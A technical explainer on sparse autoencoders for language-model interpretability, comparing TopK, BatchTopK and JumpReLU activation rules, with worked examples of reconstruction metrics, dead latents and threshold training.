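# TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders on chat-model activations: sparsity, reconstruction and what can be interpreted

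## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes an activation vector from inside a language model and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers train SAEs hoping that each direction will represent something a person can name, such as text in French or a refusal to answer. Every SAE needs a rule for choosing which directions to use for a given input. TopK and JumpReLU are two such rules that came into use for language models in 2024. TopK keeps a fixed number of directions, while JumpReLU keeps those that pass a learned threshold.

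A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text, and a chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Before a chat model processes a conversation, software puts it into a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The difference between base and chat models matters because researchers ran most comparisons of SAE designs on base models. For instance, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested base models of up to 7 billion parameters and left larger chat models for future work.

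### Activation vectors, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries. The activation vectors in this report are values of the residual stream at one token and one layer. The choice of layer is partly a matter of judgement. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took activations three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting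 the next token.

Reading such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has a direction in the space rather than its own neuron. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so they overlap a little, which does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

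A small example from the same survey shows how a vector can represent more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, the same as if none were present.

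Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons will respond to both features even though the feature directions do not overlap. SAEs also do not strictly need the superposition hypothesis. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be worth having even if the model also computes in ways the decomposition misses.

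### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector into a long list of mostly zero numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the vector:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $f$ has one entry for each of the $M$ latents (the hidden units of the SAE). $M$ is called the dictionary width and is much larger than $d$. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row per latent. Multiplying a latent's row by $x$ and adding its entry in the bias vector $b_{enc}$ gives the latent's pre-activation, which is roughly a score for how well the input matches the pattern that latent detects. The activation function $\sigma$ keeps some pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The $M$ columns of the decoder matrix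 $W_{dec}$, each with $d$ entries, are the dictionary of directions. The decoder bias $b_{dec}$ is a constant offset. Some papers subtract $b_{dec}$ from $x$ before encoding, which is equivalent to using a different $b_{enc}$.

Suppose $d$ is 768 and $M$ is 32,768, one of the sizes Gao and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. If 50 latents are active on a token, the reconstruction is the offset plus 50 of the 32,768 columns of $W_{dec}$, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

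The encoder is deliberately simple. One that searched step by step for the best combination of directions could reconstruct activations more accurately. But a language model's own layers use linear maps and simple nonlinear functions, so the model may be unable to use a feature that only an elaborate search could extract. Shi and colleagues note that no experiment has settled this argument.

Nothing in the equations guarantees that a latent matches a feature. Latents are parts of the SAE, and features are properties that the language model supposedly represents.

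### The original design and its two faults

In the design that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023, which later papers use as their baseline, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function: it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser SAE and a worse reconstruction. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but that count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so they use the sum of activations, which does have a slope. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column would halve this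 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the recipe fixes the length of each column at one.

The L1 penalty is a poor stand-in for the number of active latents because it also depends on how strongly each latent is active. Take an SAE with one latent that points in exactly the right direction, and an input of strength 1. Training sets the activation $f$ to minimise $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ the SAE returns ½, although $f = 1$ would reconstruct the input exactly. This effect, called shrinkage, reduces a feature of strength $g$ to $g - \lambda/2$, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ to zero. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives the same pattern and checks that it appears in practice by training SAEs on every layer of the residual stream of Pythia-70m, a small base model.

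Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues computed the factor by which an SAE's reconstructions are too small overall. They found that L1-trained SAEs produced reconstructions that were too small on two base models, a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B. On the one-layer model, the reconstructions got smaller as $\lambda$ rose. Gao and colleagues froze the choice of active latents in trained SAEs and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were on average higher than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, but there was no such bias in TopK SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network with known features and found that activations rose by 22.5% for the L1 design and stayed within 0.1% for TopK.

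In language models, training an SAE with L1 and then scaling its activations back up does not close the reconstruction gap. Gao and colleagues closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK this way. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues relearned the magnitudes of an L1-trained SAE while keeping its directions fixed, they recovered only a small part of what their Gated design had gained. Correcting the activations worked better in Bal's toy network, where it closed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap, but that network has only eight dimensions and 22 well-represented features, so I give the language-model results much more weight. The L1 penalty seems to worsen the directions the SAE learns, and rescaling doesn't repair those.

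The other fault lies in ReLU itself. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain it in *Jumping Ahead*, the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs. For illustration, suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 5 when its feature is present and between −1 and 1 when it is absent. ReLU sets the negative values to zero but passes a stray 0.6, so the latent counts as active on a token where its feature is missing. Lowering the latent's bias by 1 would remove these false positives, but it would also turn every true 5 into a 4, which is shrinkage again. False positives add to the count of active latents while contributing little to the reconstruction, and they make it harder to work out what the latent responds to.

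Both faults arise because the encoder uses one number both to determine whether a latent is active and to estimate how strongly. The Gated SAE uses a separate path through the encoder for each. TopK and JumpReLU achieve a similar separation with less computation by selecting some pre-activations and passing them on at full strength.

### Counting active latents

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser representation. Papers normally report the average L0 over many tokens. An average of 50 can describe an SAE that uses exactly 50 latents on every token or one that uses 10 on some and 200 on others. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range for L0.

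Some latents almost never activate. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and the JumpReLU paper uses nearly the same cut-off, fewer than one activation per 10 million tokens. Dead latents make a dictionary's stated width misleading. For example, an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents had only about 12 million live ones.

### Scoring the reconstruction

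The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error of a trivial rival that ignores its input and always returns the average activation vector $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over tokens. Explained variance is one minus FVU. FVU is also called normalised mean squared error or normalised loss in some papers.

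Take four activation vectors with two entries each. Their mean is (4, 3).

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| (3, 5) | (3, 4) | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 5) | (4, 5) | 1 | 5 |

The average squared error is 0.75 and the average squared distance from the mean is 5, so FVU is 0.75 / 5 = 0.15 and explained variance is 85%. An SAE that always returned the mean, (4, 3), would have an FVU of 1. One that always returned (0, 0) would have an average squared error of 30 and an FVU of 6, because these vectors are far from zero compared with how much they differ from each other.

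FVU weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may not match how much the model uses it. A more direct test is to run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation at the chosen layer, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. This rise is called delta loss, and it would be 0 for a perfect reconstruction. The loss here is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Wright and Sharkey cite an early example from Cunningham and colleagues in 2023, in which inserting an SAE at layer 2 of Pythia-70m raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 25 to 40. The delta loss was therefore ln(40/25), or about 0.47.

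### Why "loss recovered" flatters residual-stream SAEs

A delta loss of 0.47 means little to someone who does not know the model, and many papers therefore turn it into a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{H_{SAE} - H_{orig}}{H_{zero} - H_{orig}}$$

$H_{orig}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $H_{SAE}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_{zero}$ is its loss when a vector of zeros replaces it. The numerator is delta loss. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

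The denominator of this score is the increase in loss from zeroing the activation, which depends on where the SAE is applied. Zeroing the output of a single sublayer removes only one contribution, while zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far about the token and raises the loss far more. Suppose the ordinary loss is 2.0 and an SAE raises it to 2.2. If zeroing the activation would raise the loss to 12, the SAE recovers 98%. If zeroing would raise it only to 2.5, as it might for one sublayer's output, the SAE recovers 60%.

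Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4's residual stream, and it scored 98.2%. They also found that training a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted would take only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both figures can be true because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a rise in loss that is small compared with the rise from zeroing the activations can still cancel the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The compute figure is less misleading, but calculating it requires knowing how loss scales with compute for the model family, which outsiders usually don't know for commercial models.

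Loss recovered is still usable for ranking SAEs on the same model, layer and test text. $H_{orig}$ and $H_{zero}$ are then constants, so the ranking is exactly the same as with delta loss. It is misleading to read 98% as "nearly everything" or to compare scores across layers or models. Scores from different papers may not even share a baseline because some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zeros, as Shi and colleagues point out.

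An SAE can reconstruct activations well from few latents without being useful. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited width that uses one latent per token. It could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector and reconstruct each one perfectly (L0 of 1, FVU of 0 and delta loss of 0) without finding any structure in the model. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the curve of reconstruction against sparsity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

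## How TopK keeps a fixed number of latents

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest pre-activations on every token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher picks $k$ before training. By contrast, an L1 penalty controls the number of active latents only indirectly, and it also shrinks their activations. Makhzani and Frey proposed the TopK rule for autoencoders in 2013. Gao and colleagues adapted it to GPT-2 small and GPT-4, and most later TopK SAEs follow their recipe.

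### From activation vector to loss

Gao and colleagues first subtract from each activation vector the mean of its own entries, then rescale the vector to length one. This stops tokens with long vectors from dominating the training. The SAE then computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}))$$

The decoder is the same as in the original design, and training minimises the squared error alone:

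$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The product $W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})$ is the list of $M$ pre-activations. TopK keeps the $k$ largest unchanged and sets the other $M - k$ to zero.

The loss needs no sparsity term because the activation function guarantees sparsity. A researcher who wants an L0 of 32 can set $k$ to 32 instead of training several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ to find one that gives that L0. Without an L1 penalty, the decoder columns also don't need a fixed length, but Gao and colleagues kept them at length one because this slightly improved reconstruction.

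TopK can select a negative pre-activation if fewer than $k$ latents have positive ones. Gao and colleagues' code sets any such value to zero. The $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive, and the training curves look the same with and without this step. The equation above has no encoder bias. Adding one sped up convergence slightly but did not change the final error.

### Which weights a token changes

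Let $w_i$ be latent $i$'s row of the encoder, $d_i$ its decoder column, and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. If TopK selects latent $i$, the gradients for its weights are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(e \cdot d_i)\,(x - b_{dec}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,f_i\,e$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient. When the reconstruction has too little of $d_i$, $e \cdot d_i$ is positive, and the update makes the latent fire more strongly on similar inputs. When it has too much, $e \cdot d_i$ is negative, and the update makes the latent fire less strongly. The decoder column moves towards the error, and further the more active the latent was.

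If TopK does not select the latent, both gradients are zero, because a tiny change to its weights would still leave it outside the top $k$ and the reconstruction would stay the same. This holds whether the latent was just below the top $k$ or far below it. Training also never compares the reconstruction with the one a different choice of latents would have given.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) points out that nothing pushes the pre-activations of a TopK SAE's unselected latents towards zero, so the encoder's output need not be sparse before selection. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) reports two counts of a TopK SAE's active latents on sublayer outputs of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first includes every latent with a positive pre-activation, and the second includes only those kept by the selection. For the same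 number of active latents, reconstruction looked much worse on the first count, which means that many more than $k$ latents had positive pre-activations. L0 for a TopK SAE normally means the count after selection.

### Why latents die

A latent that TopK selects on only some tokens can still learn from those tokens, but one that is never selected gets no gradient, so its weights cannot change. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a latent can go unselected. Some latents have a negative pre-activation on every input, while others have positive pre-activations that are never among the $k$ largest.

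Many latents can be in this position before training even starts. Suppose $b_{dec}$ starts at zero, and let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. Latent $i$'s pre-activation is then

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The term $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for every token. If the average is large compared with the variation around it, latents pointing away from $\mu$ are negative on every token, while the few latents best aligned with $\mu$ fill the top $k$ every time. Simon and colleagues measure this with the ratio $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. For randomly initialised weights and $\gamma$ above about 3, they derive the share of latents that never reach the top $k$ as roughly

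$$\Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{M}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations, and $C$ is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 inputs. With 8,192 latents, $k = 64$ and $\gamma = 5$, the formula gives about 94%. Setting $t_k = 0$ shows that about 20% of latents have pre-activations that are never positive.

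Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ was a good predictor of the share of latents that start out dead (a rank correlation of 0.89 for failing to reach the top $k$). However, the worst cases were protein and vision models. GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that up to 90% of latents were dead on GPT-2 small when they used no remedies. A large average activation vector is probably not the cause, since their recipe starts $b_{dec}$ at the geometric median (a kind of central point) of a sample of activations, which cancels most of it. Their SAE had 2 million latents and $k = 32$, so the average latent was active on only about one token in 65,000. At that rate, a latent that starts with slightly lower pre-activations than similar ones can easily stop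 activating permanently. They also report that larger SAEs have a larger share of dead latents.

A small $k$ also leaves more latents dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 9,216 latents on a Gemini model's text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text for search. In these SAEs, 29% of the latents were dead at $k = 64$, 14% at $k = 128$ and 4% at $k = 256$.

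### Two remedies for dead latents

Gao and colleagues attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to two measures used together, one of which is initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent's encoder row therefore starts out parallel to its decoder column, and training then adjusts the two separately.

Starting the encoder row and decoder column parallel plausibly helps because a latent is then active when the input points along its decoder column, so adding the column to the reconstruction reduces the error from the first step. If the two started in unrelated random directions, the column would be nearly at right angles to whatever input activated the latent. Adding it would increase the error, and the gradient would push the latent's activation down.

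The other measure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents a gradient by training them to predict the error that the live latents leave behind. It works as follows:

1. The training code flags the latents that are dead by the 10-million-token cut-off.
2. On each token, AuxK takes the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
3. The decoder turns these latents' activations into a vector $\hat{e}$, which serves as a prediction of the main reconstruction error $e$.
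4. The auxiliary loss is the squared error of that prediction, and training minimises the sum

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. In the implementation that *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, $e$ counts as a constant when the code computes the gradient of the second term. The term therefore changes only the dead latents and their decoder columns, and the live latents go on learning from the main loss. A dead latent that learns a direction missing from the reconstruction can later enter the ordinary top $k$. AuxK adds only about 10% to the cost of training because the SAE has already computed the pre-activations.

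With these measures, 7% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were still dead, which is more than a million latents. In *Explanations that Transfer*, AuxK alone reduced the average number of dead latents at $k = 64$ from 2,713 to 38, although the three training runs varied a lot.

In its usual form, AuxK does not revive latents whose pre-activations are negative on every input. It applies a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations, so these latents contribute nothing to $\hat{e}$ and get no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly keeps other latents from becoming always negative during training. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without a remedy and about 25% with AuxK. Starting $b_{dec}$ at the centre of the activations brought the share close to zero. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU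 in the auxiliary loss with a function that also passes a signal for negative values. In a synthetic test, this restored the gradient to latents that were always negative.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 TopK SAEs without AuxK on the base model Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each, and report that dead latents were rarely a problem. They started training with 4,096 active latents per token and lowered the number to 50 over the first 10% of training steps, which gives many more latents a gradient early on. They considered training successful if about 10% of latents stayed inactive over 100,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues measure inactivity over a window a hundred times longer, so the two groups' percentages are not comparable.

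### What a fixed budget gets wrong

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, whether the token needs them or not. Take an SAE with five latents and $k = 3$, and two tokens with these pre-activations:

- Token A: 5.0, 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1
- Token B: 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 0.2

On token A, TopK keeps the latents with pre-activations of 5.0, 3.0 and 0.4. On token B, it keeps those with 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. In effect, TopK applies a threshold that changes from token to token. The threshold is between 0.3 and 0.4 on token A and between 1.6 and 1.8 on token B, so TopK keeps a latent at 0.4 on token A but drops one at 1.6 on token B.

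Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other latents' values as well as its own. If the latent at 2.2 had been absent on token B, TopK would have kept the one at 1.6, even though its value was the same. This makes TopK latents a little harder to interpret, since a latent can be inactive either because its pattern is missing or because three other patterns are stronger.

Gao and colleagues list the fixed count as a limitation of their method. They suspect it would be better to fix only the average number of active latents and let the number vary from token to token.

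### BatchTopK shares the budget across tokens

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies TopK to a whole batch of tokens during training, instead of to each token separately. It puts the pre-activations of all $n$ tokens in the batch into one list, keeps the $n \times k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Tokens then have $k$ active latents on average, but any single token can have more or fewer. The loss is still the squared error plus AuxK.

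In the example, $n \times k$ is 6, and the six largest of the ten values are 5.0, 3.0, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6. Token A gets two latents and token B gets four. For simplicity, the squared errors in the table assume that the five decoder columns are at right angles to each other, have length one and reconstruct both tokens exactly when all five latents are active, so the error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values.

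| | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents kept by TopK | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Squared error with TopK | 0.10 | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| Latents kept by BatchTopK | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Squared error with BatchTopK | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Both rules use six latents, but BatchTopK's total error is a ninth of TopK's. I chose these numbers to make the effect visible, and the gains on real activations are smaller.

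Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, both base models, with 4,096 tokens per batch. For an SAE with 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, each batch produces about 50 million pre-activations, and BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of them.

Ranking across a batch makes a token's active latents depend on which other tokens are processed with it. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold $\theta$. They set $\theta$ by averaging the smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps in each of a number of batches. A latent is then active whenever its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$.

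The smallest value kept in the example is 1.6. If a second batch had a smallest value of 1.2, averaging the two would give $\theta = 1.4$. A new token with pre-activations of 2.5, 1.5 and 1.3 would then have two active latents, regardless of the rest of its batch. All latents share this threshold, whereas a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate one for each. More recent work such as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also ranks activations across the batch during training and applies a single threshold afterwards.

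In BatchTopK SAEs, the number of active latents varies from token to token. In the one whose counts Bussmann and colleagues plotted, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Most of the tokens with very few active latents were the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which carries little information. Bussmann and colleagues take the wide spread as support for their view that some tokens need more latents than others.

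The beginning-of-text token example is convincing, but the overall spread is weaker evidence. A longer activation vector produces larger pre-activations, so a token can gain latents just because its vector is long. Rescaling every vector to length one, as Gao and colleagues do, would remove this effect.

BatchTopK can still leave latents dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, found that the number of dead latents rose when the average L0 was as low as 15, even with an auxiliary loss. These latents still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as live.

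### Changing the rule after training

The TopK activation function has no weights of its own, so a researcher can replace it after the SAE is trained. For example, they could keep 128 latents per token in an SAE trained with 32, or use a threshold instead of a fixed count.

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when $k$ changes after training. The squared error kept falling for values slightly above the training $k$, then rose substantially as they added more latents. The effect on the language model's next-token loss was milder. They call this overfitting to $k$. It makes sense because training optimizes the top $k$ latents on each token to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and does not optimize the lower-ranked latents to add to that reconstruction.

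Their repair, Multi-TopK, trains with more than one value of $k$ at once. If $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error with $k$ active latents, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \frac{\mathcal{L}(4k)}{8}$$

For $k = 32$, this loss is the error with 32 latents plus an eighth of the error with 128. The second term gives a gradient to the latents ranked 33rd to 128th on a token. With this loss, the extra latents no longer worsened the reconstruction at any $k$ that Gao and colleagues tested, but the error at the original $k$ was slightly higher.

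*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the HierarchicalTopK loss, which averages the squared error over every number of latents from 1 up to a maximum. The maximum was 128 in the experiments on the base model Gemma 2 2B. Computing the error for only every eighth number of latents worked equally well.

Balagansky and colleagues also examined why ordinary TopK SAEs do badly when $k$ is lowered. In SAEs trained with 128 active latents, cutting the number to 64 or 32 left many latents active less than once in 100,000 tokens. The HierarchicalTopK SAE kept significantly more of its latents in use. BatchTopK performed better when the number was increased, and its reconstruction kept improving between 128 and 512 active latents. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which the number of active latents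 already varies from token to token.

Replacing the fixed count with a threshold is less risky if the average L0 stays the same. Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs with $k = 64$ and then switched them to a threshold that gave an average L0 of 64. The TopK SAE's explained variance fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511, and the BatchTopK SAE's rose by 0.0013. Gao and colleagues found that a threshold worked as well as TopK when L0 was below the training $k$ but worse when it was above. For SAEs trained with Multi-TopK, the two rules gave almost the same results throughout.

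### Llama Scope's conversion to a threshold

Llama Scope trains its SAEs with TopK, then, as a standard step, replaces TopK with a single threshold for each SAE. The threshold is set so that an average of 50 latents are active over the training data. Pre-activations above it keep their full value.

He and colleagues use TopK during training because it lets the researcher set L0 in advance and watch the reconstruction error settle at that level. They use a threshold to read the latents afterwards because it applies to each latent separately. In the earlier example, a threshold of 1.5 would keep the latent at 1.6 on token B no matter how strong the others were.

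For the conversion, He and colleagues also had to account for the lengths of the decoder columns, which they had let vary during training. Because of this variation, a latent's pre-activation alone did not determine how much it would add to the reconstruction. A latent with a pre-activation of 2 and a column of length 3 contributes a vector of length 6, more than a latent with a pre-activation of 4 and a column of length 1. TopK therefore ranked the latents by pre-activation times column length. After training, He and colleagues rescaled every column to length one and multiplied the matching encoder weights by the old length. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged and puts all the latents on the same scale, so one threshold can be used for all of them.

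An SAE with a threshold no longer has a guaranteed L0 on new kinds of text. He et al. trained SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens and then tested them on documents of 8,192 tokens. The average L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. When they ran the SAEs on conversations processed by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model the SAEs were trained on, L0 did not rise significantly except in the SAEs for the final layer.

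## How JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent

A JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each latent and learns all of them during training. BatchTopK and Llama Scope also end up with a threshold, but it is a single one for the whole SAE, and researchers set it after training. The JumpReLU function is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

Here $z$ is a latent's pre-activation, $\theta$ is its positive threshold, and $H$ is the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.49 becomes 0, while one of 0.51 is unchanged. This fixes the fault in ReLU described earlier, because a threshold of 1 removes a stray pre-activation of 0.6 without shrinking a true one of 5.

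The function is older than its use in SAEs. Erichson and colleagues named it in 2019, in work on defending neural networks against adversarial attacks. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought it to SAEs for language models in *Jumping Ahead*, where training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The term $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents on the token, so each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, activating one more latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.01. The penalty is the same for weak and strong activations, so it doesn't cause shrinkage.

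Gated SAEs, an earlier design from the same group, use one encoder path to select latents and another to estimate their strength. They apply the L1 penalty only to the selecting path. When the two paths share their weights up to a scaling factor, a Gated SAE computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE but is trained with a different loss.

### Why the threshold gets no ordinary gradient

Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 0.8 on some token and a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.51 does not change the loss, because the latent's activation is still 0.8 and the latent still counts as active. The loss changes only in a single jump, when the threshold passes 0.8. The derivative with respect to the threshold is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so ordinary gradient descent would leave every threshold at its starting value.

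The L0 term gives the encoder and decoder weights no gradient either, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't add one. In their method, these weights learn only to reconstruct the activations, as in TopK, and the thresholds alone control sparsity.

The thresholds still need a gradient, which comes from averaging over tokens. The loss on one token jumps when the threshold crosses the latent's pre-activation, but the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly. Suppose 0.2% of tokens give the latent a pre-activation between 0.50 and 0.51. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 switches the latent off on those tokens, so the average L0 falls by 0.002. The average squared error also changes, depending on how much the latent improved the reconstruction on those tokens. Both changes shrink in proportion to the step, so the average loss has a slope.

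### The gradient of the expected loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive this slope exactly. For latent $i$, with decoder column $d_i$, pre-activation $z_i$ and reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, it is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot e \;\big|\; z_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

The first term in the large brackets is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off, taken over tokens where its pre-activation is exactly at the threshold (the condition after the vertical bar). The second term, $\lambda$, is the penalty saved by switching it off. The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, or roughly how many tokens a small change in the threshold would affect. It is never negative, so it scales the gradient without changing its sign.

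At the threshold itself, it is ambiguous whether the reconstruction includes the latent. The formula counts half of its contribution. To see why, let $r$ be the error with the latent switched off. Switching it on at strength $\theta$ changes the squared error from $\lVert r \rVert^2$ to $\lVert r - \theta d \rVert^2$, which is a reduction of

$$2\theta\, d \cdot r - \theta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 = 2\theta\, d \cdot \left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta d\right)$$

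The vector in the last bracket is the error that remains after adding half of the latent's contribution.

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5, and $d \cdot e$ averages 0.03 on tokens where the latent's pre-activation is at the threshold. The reconstruction term is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.03.

- If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the bracket is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. The gradient is positive, so gradient descent lowers the threshold and the latent becomes active on more tokens.
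- If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the bracket is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02. The gradient is negative, so the threshold rises and the latent becomes active on fewer tokens.

A direct calculation gives the same 0.03. If $d$ has length one and the latent's contribution is 0.5, then $d \cdot r$ is 0.03 + 0.5/2 = 0.28. With the latent off, the squared error along $d$ is 0.28² = 0.0784. With it on, the squared error is (0.28 − 0.5)² = 0.0484. The latent overshoots, but it still reduces the squared error by 0.03, so turning it on lowers the total loss if the sparsity penalty is 0.01 but not if it is 0.05.

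The formula also gives the value at which a threshold settles. For an idealised latent whose pre-activation always equals the amount of $d$ missing from the reconstruction, $d \cdot r$ equals $\theta$ at the threshold, so the reconstruction term is $\theta^2$. The gradient is zero when $\theta^2 = \lambda$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives a threshold of 0.1. Features weaker than 0.1 are removed and stronger ones keep their full strength, whereas an L1 penalty would weaken every feature.

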